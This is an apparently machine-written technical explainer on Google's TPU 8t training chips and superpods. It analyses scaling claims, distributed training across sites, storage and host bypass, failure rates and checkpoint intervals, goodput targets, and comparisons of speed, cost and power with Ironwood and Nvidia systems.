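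Electricity is the main reason to spread a job over several sites. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, point out that moving data over fibre is far easier than moving electrical power. One Virgo network can extend across several data centres, and Google's wide-area network links campuses that are further apart. Lin (2026), in *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips*, reports that Google also discussed power constraints when it presented these plans at the SEMICON Taiwan semiconductor conference in September.

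Distance makes the gradient exchange much harder. If each of the eight Virgo networks were at a different site and added up its own gradients first, an all-reduce in the trillion-parameter example would still require each site to send 3.5 TB per step. To do this within the 19 ms of arithmetic in the dense example, each site would need a connection of about 1.5 Pb/s in each direction. Light also takes about 5 ms to travel 1,000 km through fibre, and the ring method needs several such trips in sequence.

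Google has shown that training across several superpods and sites works, though at a smaller scale. It trained Gemini 2.5 on several TPU v5p pods of 8,960 chips in different data centres, synchronising them at every step. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the chips were computing 93.4% of the time. This figure, called goodput, does not measure how much faster the run was than it would have been on a single pod.

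The closest thing to a test at a million chips is a simulation by Google researchers in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a machine with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. They compared ordinary data parallelism with a method that divides the machine into "learners", which train separate copies of the model without waiting for one another.

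In this method, each learner trains on its own data and sends 1/24 of its model at each step to a central program on ordinary processors. That program merges the changes from whichever learners are available and sends back the result, while the learners continue training. If a chip fails, only the learner using it has to stop or reorganise. The method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism, which makes it better suited to links between distant sites.

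The first two columns of figures below are goodput in the simulation. The last follows from them, with 8 times as the ideal.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | Increase in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, whole job stops after a failure | 72% | 27% | 3.0 times |
| Data parallelism, job continues with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 5.3 times |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 7.2 times |
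| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 7.5 times |

By this measure, ordinary data parallelism is far from linear scaling, while training with 16 learners comes close. But the failure rate is an assumption, and all four methods would do better with more reliable chips. The simulation also leaves out utilisation, so it doesn't count time chips lose to slow communication or to having too few tokens each.

The researchers trained real models with these simulated failures, using thousands of chips at most. With 8 learners and the failure rate of a 1.2-million-chip system, a 5-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for the version trained with data parallelism. Their largest models had 9 billion parameters, so the effect on a trillion-parameter model remains uncertain.

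Another test measured training time when extra computers became available at other sites for part of a run. With four times the usual computing power for half of the work, the ideal training time would be 62.5% of normal. The learners took 62%, while data parallelism took 80%, partly because its chips had to exchange gradients over longer distances.

In these experiments, Douillard and colleagues even moved away from a single software controller, giving each learner its own Pathways process because one process for the whole machine could have become a bottleneck. A million chips "in a single logical cluster" could therefore mean many loosely connected jobs that contribute to one model.

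Google's claim of near-linear scaling is best read as a design target. Google hasn't said which training method the claim assumes, what counts as near-linear, or which measurements support it. Koley and Singh repeated the claim in May without adding measurements. StorageReview wrote that no deployment had yet reached a million chips. In November, Google Cloud was advertising clusters of over a million TPUs, although the 8t wasn't yet generally available. That month Google (2026) published ten results on the industry benchmark MLPerf Training, all from Ironwood and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems.

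### Bypassing the host

A TPU's host is the ordinary server processor that runs the operating system and prepares the chip's work. In earlier generations, data from the network also passed through the host's memory. TPUDirect lets the network card read and write the TPU's HBM itself. Google has two versions, one for traffic between chips and one for storage:

| Transfer | Older path | TPUDirect path |
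|---|---|---|
| Between chips in different superpods (TPUDirect RDMA) | HBM, host memory, network card, network, network card, host memory, HBM | HBM, network card, network, network card, HBM |
| From storage to a chip (TPUDirect Storage) | Storage, network, network card, host memory, HBM | Storage, network, network card, HBM |

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. Bypassing host memory shortens the delay and saves a lot of memory bandwidth. On the older path, the host writes every byte to its memory and then reads it back. A chip that sends and receives 50 GB/s in each direction would use 200 GB/s of the host's memory bandwidth, and four such chips would use 800 GB/s. Virgo's faster links would be hard to use fully without a direct path.

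StorageReview notes that Nvidia has offered the same kind of direct access for years and quotes a gain of about ten times over the path through the host. Google has not published a comparable figure for TPUDirect RDMA.

### What "10x faster storage access" means

Google says storage access is ten times faster when training on the TPU 8t than when training on Ironwood. That figure combines the effects of TPUDirect Storage and a faster version of Managed Lustre, Google's storage service. The service is based on Lustre, a file system that spreads data over many servers so that they can deliver it in parallel. The new version of Managed Lustre provides 10 TB/s in total.

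Gupta and Mugazambi write that TPUDirect Storage effectively doubles the bandwidth for large transfers. If the doubling and the tenfold gain measure the same thing, the remaining factor of five most likely comes from the faster storage service. Gupta and Mugazambi don't describe the Ironwood system used in the comparison, so a customer who already uses fast storage might gain less.

At 10 TB/s, reading a 100-petabyte dataset takes about 2.8 hours. The rate is only about 1 GB/s for each of a superpod's 9,600 chips, but text needs far less. At four bytes per token, a batch of 40 million tokens is just 160 MB. Faster reading should help most with images and video, which take up much more space.

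Fast storage also helps with checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's state from which a job can restart. For a trillion parameters, the master weights and the optimiser's two running averages take 12 TB in FP32, which the storage system could write in 1.2 seconds at full speed. StorageReview says checkpoints for leading models can reach hundreds of terabytes. Writing 200 TB would take 20 seconds at full speed, or more than three minutes at a tenth of that speed.

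Training data often has to be moved to Google's storage first, which can easily take longer than reading it during training. Koley and Singh calculate that moving one petabyte to Google takes 22.2 hours over a 100 Gb/s connection and 0.7 hours over a 3.2 Tb/s one.

### The Axion hosts

The 8t's hosts use Google's own Axion processors. Hosts for earlier TPUs used x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make for servers. According to StorageReview, the hosts decode and shuffle the training data, run the control software for JAX and XLA, organise checkpoints, and start each piece of work on the TPUs. If a host falls behind on any of these tasks, its TPUs may have to wait, and so may every other chip in the same collective operation.

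This work is still needed with TPUDirect. Compressed video, for example, must be decoded before a model can train on it, so the direct path from storage is most useful for data that is ready to use. Google's experiments with separate learners also use host memory. After each step, a learner copies its updated model to its hosts' memory, and the hosts can then send parts of it to other sites without taking up extra HBM.

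Google gives two reasons why the new hosts should cause fewer delays, but it isn't clear that both apply to the 8t. In describing the 8i, Vahdat writes that Google doubled the number of host processors per server and kept their workloads apart by assigning them separate regions of memory. StorageReview attributes both changes to the 8t as well. Ironwood has four TPUs per host, according to Jouppi and colleagues, and ServeTheHome reports two per Axion processor for the 8i. Neither source gives the ratio for the 8t.

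## Failures, cooling and the 97% target

Vahdat writes that the TPU 8t is "engineered to target" a goodput of more than 97%, which means that a job should lose less than 3% of its time to faults and restarts. In a 30-day run, 3% is about 22 hours. Google hasn't published a measured goodput for the 8t or specified how many chips the target covers.

### How one chip can stop a job

A collective operation can't finish without every chip's contribution. Training programs also usually fix each chip's share of the work before they start, so no other chip can fill in for one that fails.

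A complete chip failure is the easiest kind to find, because it normally produces an error message or a lost connection. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that software typically detected such failures in about a minute and located them in 2 to 15 minutes.

A slow chip is harder to find. One running at 90% of normal speed can slow thousands of healthy chips to 90% as well, without any error message. In a hang, the job makes no progress although its programs are still running. Nvidia's communication software can wait 30 or 60 minutes before reporting a hang. Hangs made up about 10% of the incidents in ByteDance's three-month sample.

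Some faulty chips keep working at full speed but produce wrong numbers, a problem called silent data corruption. The cause may be ageing or a manufacturing defect that factory tests missed. An all-reduce then adds the wrong gradient to a sum that every chip receives, which spreads the error and hides where it came from. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of offline testing to find the machines responsible.

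### A failure every few hours

Suppose a chip lasts five years on average, or 43,800 hours, and chips fail independently. Among 9,600 chips, the average time between failures is:

43,800 hours / 9,600 ≈ 4.6 hours

The five-year figure is an assumption, but it is close to what Meta saw on Nvidia's chips. Wan and colleagues report that Meta had one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, or one failure per GPU every 5.1 years.

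Google's older hardware failed less often. Zu and colleagues report that 0.08% of TPU v4 machines, each with four chips and a host, failed per day. At that rate, the 2,400 trays in an 8t superpod would have a failure about every 12.5 hours. Cables and optical switches would add a few more failures.

The newer evidence from Gemini 2.5 is harder to use because Google didn't say how many TPU v5p pods the training run used. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. If each chip failed once every five years on average, it would take about 88,000 chips, or ten pods, to produce two failures an hour. Either the run was about that large, or its hardware failed more often.

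With one failure every 4.6 hours, a job can lose about 8 minutes per failure and still reach 97% goodput. A job on all 14 superpods of a Virgo network would have a failure every 20 minutes and could lose only 35 seconds each time.

### How often to save a checkpoint

A job that restarts from a checkpoint has to repeat the work it had done since that save. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work but take more time to save. If *C* is the time to save a checkpoint, *T* the interval between checkpoints, *M* the average time between failures and *R* the recovery time, the share of time lost is roughly:

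*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*) + *R*/*M*

The middle term is the repeated work, since a failure comes halfway through an interval on average. As *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains, the loss is smallest when the first two terms are equal, which gives the Young-Daly rule:

*T* = √(2*CM*)

With *M* at 4.6 hours (16,425 seconds) and checkpoints that take 5 seconds, the best interval is 405 seconds, or just under 7 minutes. The time lost per failure is then:

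| Cause | Calculation | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Saving checkpoints | 16,425 / 405 × 5 s | 203 s |
| Repeating work | 405 / 2 | 203 s |
| Recovery | What remains of the allowance | 87 s |
| Total allowance | 3% of 16,425 s | 493 s |

So 97% goodput requires recovery in under 90 seconds if each checkpoint takes 5 seconds. The rule is an approximation, but the more exact version in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) lengthens the interval only from 405 to 411 seconds.

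The save time has a large effect. The table includes the 1.2 and 20 seconds calculated earlier for checkpoints of 12 TB and 200 TB:

| Time to save | Best interval | Time lost before recovery | Longest recovery for 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 3.3 min | 1.2% | 4.9 min |
| 5 s | 6.8 min | 2.5% | 87 s |
| 20 s | 13.5 min | 4.9% | Not possible |
| 60 s | 23.4 min | 8.5% | Not possible |

Above about 7.4 seconds, saving and repeated work use up the whole 3%, even if recovery takes no time at all.

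These figures assume that training stops during each save. Many systems instead copy the model's state to nearby memory and send it to storage while training continues. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) counts only the work lost during a save, so a 50-second save during which training runs at 90% of normal speed counts as 5 seconds. ByteDance saves a checkpoint at every step, with backups on other machines, and this takes less than 0.9% of its time. In the superpod example, that would leave almost six minutes for each recovery.

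### From a fault to a restart

Zu and colleagues describe the recovery process on TPU v4. A monitoring program on each host checks the four chips, their links and their connections to the host. If it finds a serious fault, it alerts Google's scheduler, Borg, which warns the job so that it can save a last checkpoint if possible. Once the optical switches have connected a spare cube, its machines run a small sample workload as a health check before the job loads its checkpoint. The faulty hardware goes for repair.

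ServeTheHome gives no timings for recovery on the 8t. Reconfiguring the torus takes about ten seconds on TPU v4. If it takes as long on the 8t, and loading a 50 TB checkpoint takes five seconds, an 87-second recovery would leave about 72 seconds to find the fault, check the new hardware and restart the software.

Packets can go around a bad link, so it doesn't always require a new cube. If the link from chip A to chip B along the X axis fails, a packet can move one step along Y, make its X hop there, and step back along Y. TPU v4 did this when an optical switch was unavailable, but it set the routes when a job started and couldn't change them until the next restart. Vahdat writes that the 8t can route around faulty ICI links without interrupting the job.

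The detour still slows training, because two streams of traffic share the same links. With one optical switch unavailable, training steps on TPU v4 took 0.5% to 8.6% longer, and 2.6% longer for a large language model.

A job with several copies of the model can also continue without the failed part. In the Gemini 2.5 run, the system dropped the affected slice and kept training at about 97% of normal throughput while the slice recovered. *Gemini 2.5* reports losing tens of seconds per interruption, compared with ten minutes or more when the whole job waited for healthy machines. A ten-minute wait every 4.6 hours would by itself take up 3.7% of the time, so a superpod with that failure rate must recover faster to reach 97%.

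### How many chips are healthy at once

Replacing a cube works only if a healthy one is available. Google's *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) states that at least 130 of an Ironwood superpod's 144 cubes are available 95% of the time, and at least 125 are available 99% of the time. A single bad chip or link makes a cube count as unhealthy, although smaller jobs can still use the rest of it.

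Vasudev and Pichika treat the cubes as independent and call this approach the blueprint for the eighth generation. If 130 cubes are available at 95% confidence, their formula implies each cube is healthy about 93.5% of the time. If the 8t has 150 equally reliable cubes, about 135 of them, or 8,640 chips, would be available at the same confidence. All 150 would be healthy less than 0.01% of the time.

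A long job on all 9,600 chips is therefore unlikely to be practical unless the 8t is much more reliable than Ironwood. Smaller jobs leave room for spares. Jouppi and colleagues give the example of running four 2,048-chip jobs on Ironwood, which leaves 16 cubes spare. The same four jobs would leave 22 of the 150 cubes spare on an 8t superpod.

### Finding slow and faulty chips

Google collects network measurements at intervals of less than a millisecond to find slow chips and congested links. Siman-Tov and Singh write that software automatically identifies stragglers, or nodes that have slowed down, and that Google has added similar detection for hangs. Detecting hangs could save a lot of time, since a single 30-minute hang uses up the 3% allowance for almost 17 hours of training.

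Google relies on deterministic training to find silent errors, meaning that the same inputs always produce exactly the same numbers. When a step of the Gemini 2.5 run looked suspicious, the system immediately repeated it and compared checksums from each chip. A chip whose checksum had changed was probably faulty. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall, revealed real hardware errors. It usually identified the faulty chip within minutes, which could take many hours in earlier large runs.

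Detecting errors quickly also protects the checkpoints. If a chip corrupts the model and the job then saves a checkpoint, restarting from that checkpoint brings the error back. Software therefore has to keep older checkpoints for at least as long as an error might go unnoticed.

Ironwood added two hardware checks. Its MXU can run built-in tests before installation and later in the data centre. A second circuit repeats randomly chosen VPU operations on a different part of the unit when that part would otherwise be idle, and compares the results. Jouppi and colleagues report that this doesn't slow training and has caught faulty chips that every other test had missed.

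At Hot Chips, Google presented in-field testing during idle cycles as a new feature of the eighth generation. ServeTheHome's report doesn't explain how this testing differs from Ironwood's checks. It may cover more parts of the chip or run more often.

### How 97% compares with earlier runs

Google and ByteDance have both reported 97% before, on other hardware:

| Run | Hardware | Reported share of time |
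|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | TPU v4 superpods | 97%, up from 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Several TPU v5p pods of 8,960 chips | 93.4% |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 GPUs for three months | Up to 97% |
| TPU 8t | Not specified | Over 97% (target) |

ByteDance's result is the closest comparison because its job used as many chips as an 8t superpod. It shows that 97% is achievable at this scale, at least on GPUs. ByteDance did this partly by replacing a whole group of suspect machines at once instead of keeping the job waiting while engineers looked for the exact fault.

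The figures for Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 come from machines of different sizes. For Gemini Ultra, Google kept a few cubes in each superpod as standbys, and *Gemini* reports that the company still expected silent errors to affect training every week or two. For Gemini 2.5, dropping and restoring slices took about half of the 6.6% of time lost, and rare cases where that method failed took the rest. Three 40-second interruptions an hour would account for the first half. If each had lasted ten minutes, the run would have lost half its time.

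The 93.4% for Gemini 2.5 may also overstate useful progress, because about 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks while engineers debugged the model. Without those steps, the figure falls to about 89%. Google would need to specify whether its 97% target for the 8t includes them.

Google's researchers use "goodput" in more than one way. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, by Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, divides it into three measures. Scheduling goodput is the share of time in which all the chips a job needs are available together. Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which the job makes progress. Program goodput measures how efficiently the program runs. The paper reports scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of all sizes. A job with 95% scheduling goodput and 97% runtime goodput would make progress only about 92% of the time. Vahdat describes the 8t's target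 as "useful, productive compute time", which seems closest to runtime goodput.

A slow chip or a detour around a bad link reduces utilisation, but runtime goodput can stay the same if the job never stops. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026), Google reports utilisation of up to 57.4% on its cloud TPUs. With 97% goodput, a run at that utilisation would average about 56% of peak FLOPS. Raising goodput from 93.4% to 97% would add as much useful work as raising utilisation from 57.4% to 59.6%.

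### Cooling the chips and the optics

Google links failures to temperature through the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of a chemical process is proportional to:

e^(−*E*/*kT*)

*E* is the energy needed to start the process, *k* is a physical constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. According to ServeTheHome's account of the talk, chemical degradation and wear in chips roughly double for every 10 to 15 °C rise in temperature.

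If hotter chips made a superpod fail twice as often, the average time between failures would drop from 4.6 to 2.3 hours. With 5-second checkpoints and 87-second recoveries, goodput would fall from 97% to about 95.5%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the equation applies to gradual wear, not software faults or poor assembly.

Google has used liquid cooling for all its training TPUs since v3 in 2018. Liquid removes much more heat from a small space than air does. TPU v3 sent coolant around the board in a loop, so the liquid got warmer as it passed from chip to chip. Later boards use manifolds, which split the flow so that every chip gets cool liquid. The 8t uses Google's fourth generation of liquid cooling.

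The 8t tray is also the first on which Google uses liquid instead of air to cool the optics, the parts that convert electrical signals into light and back. A superpod of 150 cubes would have 14,400 fibres leaving its cubes. If 0.005% of them failed per day, the rate that Zu and colleagues give for ICI cables on TPU v4, the superpod would lose a fibre link about every 33 hours.

Cooling won't prevent all of these failures. In a talk about the optics in the sixth TPU generation, Google engineer Ryohei Urata said that Google had eliminated laser failures but still had dozens of smaller problems, including firmware, wire connections and circuit-board quality, according to Converge Digest.

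## How the TPU 8t compares with Ironwood

Google states its main performance claims for the TPU 8t as ratios to Ironwood, the previous generation. The Ironwood figures below come from Google Cloud's documentation and from Jouppi and colleagues.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | 8t ÷ Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip** | | | |
| Highest published peak | 4.61 PFLOPS in FP8 | 12.6 PFLOPS in FP4 | 2.73 |
| Peak in FP8 | 4.61 PFLOPS | 6.3 PFLOPS (inferred) | 1.37 |
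| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 216 GB | 1.13 |
| HBM bandwidth | 7,380 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 0.88 |
| VMEM | 128 MB | 128 MB | 1 |
| ICI bandwidth, both directions | 9.6 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s | 2 |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 100 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s | 4 |
| Host processor | x86 | Google Axion (Arm) | |
| **Superpod** | | | |
| Chips | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1.04 |
| Highest published peak | 42.5 EFLOPS in FP8 | 121 EFLOPS in FP4 | 2.85 |
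| HBM capacity | 1.77 PB | 2.07 PB | 1.17 |

Only scale-out bandwidth grew faster than the headline arithmetic rate, which is given in FP8 for Ironwood and FP4 for the 8t. ICI bandwidth doubled, growing more than the inferred FP8 rate but less than the headline rate. An Ironwood chip can do about 7,700 FP8 operations for every byte it can send to its neighbours, while an 8t can do about 5,250 in FP8 or 10,500 in FP4. A training run that moves from FP8 on Ironwood to the 8t therefore has more ICI bandwidth per operation if it stays in FP8, but less if it switches to FP4.

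### Where "nearly 3x" comes from

Vahdat writes that the 8t delivers "nearly 3x the compute performance per pod" of the previous generation. Dividing 121 exaflops by 42.5 gives 2.85, so the claim matches the published peaks, but the first figure is for four-bit numbers and the second for eight-bit ones. The ratio has three factors:

2 (FP4 instead of FP8) × 1.37 (a faster chip in the same format) × 1.04 (more chips) ≈ 2.85

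An 8t superpod is therefore only about 1.4 times as fast as an Ironwood superpod at equal precision. StorageReview also attributes most of the increase in computing speed to native FP4. The split between the first two factors depends on the inferred FP8 rate, which Google hasn't confirmed.

The full ratio is still a fair comparison for work that can run entirely in FP4, because Ironwood runs FP4 no faster than FP8. FP8 is also the right baseline for training on Ironwood, since *A developer's guide to training with Ironwood TPUs* (Yu and Berry, 2026) recommends it for weights, intermediate values and gradients.

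Real training recipes mix formats, which reduces the gain. With 85% of the matrix arithmetic in FP4 and 15% in BF16, as in the earlier example, the 8t's average peak is about 8.7 PFLOPS. Ironwood would average about 4.0 PFLOPS, using FP8 in place of FP4. The 8t chip would be 2.2 times as fast as Ironwood, and its superpod 2.3 times as fast as Ironwood's.

Google made a similar comparison when it launched Ironwood. In *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs*, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2025) wrote that Ironwood had ten times the peak performance of TPU v5p. That figure is Ironwood's FP8 rate divided by v5p's rate, which is the same in FP8 and BF16. In BF16, Ironwood's peak performance was five times that of v5p.

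### More memory, but slower

The 8t has 12.5% more HBM than Ironwood but 11.5% less bandwidth to it. It uses six memory stacks instead of eight. Capacity still rose because each stack holds 36 GB instead of 24. Bandwidth per stack rose only 18%, from about 920 to 1,088 GB/s, which was too little to make up for the two missing stacks. Even with 384 more chips, an 8t superpod has about 8% less total HBM bandwidth than an Ironwood superpod.

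The two capacity figures probably use the same units. StorageReview describes the TPU 8t's memory stacks as 12 chips high, so each chip holds 3 GB, and eight such chips would make one of Ironwood's 24 GB stacks. However, Google Cloud gives Ironwood's 192 in both gigabytes and gibibytes. If Ironwood's figure is in gibibytes and the TPU 8t's is in gigabytes, Ironwood has 206 GB, only 5% less than the TPU 8t's 216 GB.

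The 8t's extra memory may be more useful to software than a 12.5% increase would normally be. Each of Ironwood's two compute dies has its own 96 GB, whereas on an 8t with a single die, one program could use all 216 GB directly.

The 8t has much more arithmetic throughput relative to its memory bandwidth than Ironwood. Ironwood's peak FP8 rate divided by its HBM bandwidth is about 625 operations per byte, compared with about 965 for the 8t in FP8 and 1,930 in FP4. For the 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix used earlier, with results in BF16, Ironwood needs about 350 tokens in FP8 before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The 8t needs about 590 in FP8 and 680 in FP4.

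The next table compares the chips on two sizes of that matrix product and on an optimiser update. Each time is the longer of the arithmetic time at peak rate and the HBM transfer time. For each parameter, the update reads four FP32 numbers and writes three, a total of 28 bytes.

| Work on one chip | Ironwood, FP8 | TPU 8t, FP8 (inferred) | TPU 8t, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product, 8,192 tokens | 238 µs | 175 µs | 87 µs |
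| Matrix product, 256 tokens | 9.9 µs | 11.2 µs | 5.9 µs |
| Updating a billion parameters | 3.8 ms | 4.3 ms | 4.3 ms |

The 8t gets its full advantage over Ironwood with 8,192 tokens. With 256 tokens, it is slower than Ironwood in FP8 because the HBM transfer takes longer than the arithmetic on both chips, and Ironwood has more bandwidth. Switching the 8t to FP4 halves the size of the weights, which makes it 1.7 times as fast as Ironwood with 256 tokens. The optimiser update uses 32-bit numbers with either format, so the 8t takes 13% longer than Ironwood to do it.

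Workloads that read a lot of data from HBM but do little computation on it therefore gain the least. They include mixture-of-experts layers in which each expert receives few tokens, and text generation during reinforcement learning. For this kind of generation, Google recommends the 8i, which has 17% more memory bandwidth than Ironwood.

Gupta and Mugazambi describe the 8t as optimised for "embedding-heavy workloads", but an embedding lookup limited by HBM bandwidth can't run faster on the 8t than on Ironwood unless the table uses a narrower format or the chip makes better use of each read. The 8t's doubled ICI bandwidth would help more, since recommendation models also have to send the fetched rows between chips.

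### Why Google stayed with HBM3E

The TPU 8t and Ironwood both use HBM3E memory, while Nvidia and AMD chose the newer HBM4 for competing chips. Tom's Hardware describes Google's choice as an apparent trade-off over cost and yield (the share of manufactured parts that work).

The 8t has less memory bandwidth than Ironwood partly because Google gave it only six HBM3E stacks. Eight of the same stacks would provide about 8,700 GB/s, 18% more than Ironwood has, and the 8i has nearly that much bandwidth with eight HBM3E stacks. According to ServeTheHome, Google said at Hot Chips that it used six because training needs less HBM than inference for each unit of computing power.

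Google's Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 also helps "overcome memory bandwidth bottlenecks", because fewer bits per parameter mean less data to move. This applies to the weights and inputs of FP4 layers, but not to the parts of training that stay in BF16 or FP32.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the 8i Max, which has twice the 8i's memory bandwidth, may be another way to avoid moving to HBM4. But it also has twice the compute, so its ratio of compute to memory bandwidth is the same as the 8i's.

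### Time to reach 10^26 operations

California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A dense model with 500 billion parameters would reach that number after training on about 33 trillion tokens, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

Suppose a run uses a whole superpod at 35% utilisation. On the 8t in FP4, it would take:

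10^26 / (121 × 10^18 × 0.35) ≈ 2.4 million seconds ≈ 27 days

| Superpod and format | Peak for this mix of formats | Days to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t, all FP4 | 121 EFLOPS | 27 |
| TPU 8t, 85% FP4 and 15% BF16 | 83 EFLOPS (inferred) | 40 |
| TPU 8t, all FP8 | 60 EFLOPS (inferred) | 55 |
| Ironwood, all FP8 | 42.5 EFLOPS | 78 |
| Ironwood, 85% FP8 and 15% BF16 | 37 EFLOPS | 89 |

The figures leave out time lost to failures, which would add about 3% at the 97% goodput Google is aiming for. They also assume that every chip is healthy. The earlier estimate of healthy cubes gives 8,640 chips in the 8t superpod and 130 cubes in the Ironwood one. With those numbers, the first row would rise to 30 days and the Ironwood FP8 row to 86.

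Assuming 35% utilisation in every row probably overstates FP4's speed. Faster multipliers don't shorten the time memory and links take to move a given number of bytes, so a faster format usually achieves a smaller share of its peak. Even so, an FP4 run on the 8t would finish before an FP8 run at 35% utilisation as long as its own utilisation stayed above about 17.5%.

Google's Vahdat writes that the 8t "is built to reduce the frontier model development cycle from months to weeks". In the example, going from 78 days on Ironwood to 27 on the 8t fits that description, but going to 55 days while staying in FP8 does not, because 55 days is still nearly two months.

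A development cycle also includes preparing data, running small experiments, and later rounds of training and testing. A faster superpod doesn't shorten all of these equally. If this other work took 60 days (an invented figure) and didn't get faster, the whole cycle would go from 138 days to 87, a speedup of about 1.6 times.

Vahdat and Lohmeyer instead make the months-to-weeks claim about clusters of more than a million TPUs, as does Google Cloud's product page. With perfect scaling, a million 8t chips running at 35% of their FP4 peak would complete 10^26 operations in about six hours and about 10^28 in four weeks. At that scale, the claim only makes sense for training runs about a hundred times larger than the example.

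It also mixes two sources of speed. Google was already advertising clusters of hundreds of thousands of Ironwood chips in 2025. Moving from 300,000 Ironwood chips to a million 8t chips would raise total peak speed about nine times, with a factor of 3.3 from using more chips and 2.7 from the new chip and its FP4 format. A customer could get the 3.3 times increase by renting more Ironwood chips, if Google had enough available.

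### Performance per dollar

Gupta and Mugazambi claim that the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar for "large-scale training". They don't specify the model, the number format or the number of chips, or say whether the dollars are a rental price or Google's own costs. They are somewhat more specific about the 8i, claiming up to 80% better performance per dollar for large mixture-of-experts models that have to respond quickly. In November 2026 Google Cloud's product page linked to prices for Ironwood but not for the 8t, so customers couldn't check the 8t claim.

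The 2.7 figure is very close to 2.73, the ratio of the two chips' published peaks. xpu.pub treats it simply as the training speedup with FP4 data. Google may have calculated it from peak rates, assuming that the two chips cost about the same per hour. If Google measured real training runs instead, the match is a coincidence.

The price that the claim implies depends on how much faster the 8t really is. The same reasoning applies to power, since Google also claims up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt:

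| Formats compared | Speed per chip | Price per chip implied by 2.7x per dollar | Power per chip implied by 2x per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 on the 8t, FP8 on Ironwood | 2.73 times | About the same | 1.37 times |
| The mixed recipes above | 2.17 times | 20% lower | 1.08 times |
| FP8 on both | 1.37 times | 49% lower | 0.68 times |

The 8t could plausibly be somewhat cheaper than Ironwood because it has fewer memory stacks and, if the reports are right, one compute die instead of two. Half the price would be more surprising for a chip that is faster in every format, so the figure of 2.7 times the performance per dollar is most likely based on running much of the work in FP4. If the two chips cost the same, a customer who trains in FP8 should expect about 1.4 times the performance per dollar.

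### Performance per watt and total power

Google says both the 8t and the 8i deliver up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt, even though the two chips do different work. At Hot Chips, it credited the 8t's gain to efficient mixed-precision training, which suggests that the figure isn't simply a ratio of peak FP4 and FP8 performance. But Google hasn't published the training recipe, the measured power or which parts of the system it counted.

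The size of an efficiency gain depends heavily on how efficiency is measured. In 2024, Vahdat and two co-authors recommended judging chips by their average power on real work, counting only useful progress. Jouppi and colleagues cite this advice but mostly use a simpler measure, peak speed divided by the power that the cooling system is designed to remove. On that measure, Ironwood is about 5.6 times as efficient as TPU v5p. When they estimated carbon emissions from electricity using measured performance per watt, the improvement between the same two chips was only about 3.7 times. If Google's figure for the 8t is based on peak rates, the gain in practice could be well below two times.

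Differences in number format complicate comparisons of performance per watt, as they do comparisons of speed. A year earlier, ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) noted that Google's claim that Ironwood has twice Trillium's performance per watt might not compare the same data type.

Google has published no power rating for the 8t chip or its superpod. The best starting point is ServeTheHome's figure of 10 MW for an Ironwood superpod, which works out at about 1.1 kW per chip, including whatever share of the hosts, network and cooling the 10 MW covers. Applying the ratios in the table gives these estimates for the 8t:

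| Formats behind the 2x claim | Power per 8t chip | Power per 8t superpod |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 on the 8t, FP8 on Ironwood | 1.5 kW | 14 MW |
| The mixed recipes above | 1.2 kW | 11 MW |
| FP8 on both | 0.7 kW | 7 MW |

Since Google says "up to" twice, the real power could be higher than the table shows. Having half as many chips per rack is consistent with a hotter chip but doesn't prove it. The most reasonable guess seems to be 11 to 14 MW.

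The 78-day Ironwood run would use about 19 GWh of electricity at a constant 10 MW. If the 8t does the same work with half the energy, its run would use about 9 GWh, even though its superpod may draw more power at any moment. Actual power draw would vary during the run because thousands of chips start and stop computing together. Ironwood has hardware and software that smooth the resulting swings of several megawatts, and Vahdat writes that the eighth generation adjusts its power draw to demand in real time.

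## How the TPU 8t compares with Nvidia's training systems

Nvidia builds its main training systems as racks of 72 GPUs. The GB300 NVL72 uses Blackwell Ultra chips, and the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 uses Rubin chips, with one of Nvidia's Vera host processors for every two GPUs. Inside a rack, links called NVLink connect the GPUs through switches. Between racks, data travels over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a network designed for supercomputers. NVLink corresponds to the ICI in a superpod, and the network between racks corresponds to Virgo.

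Customers can already use both racks. Nvidia marks the Vera Rubin rack "Available Now" on its product page, and Nvidia (2026) reported in November that cloud providers around the world were offering it. The TPU 8t was still "coming soon" that month.

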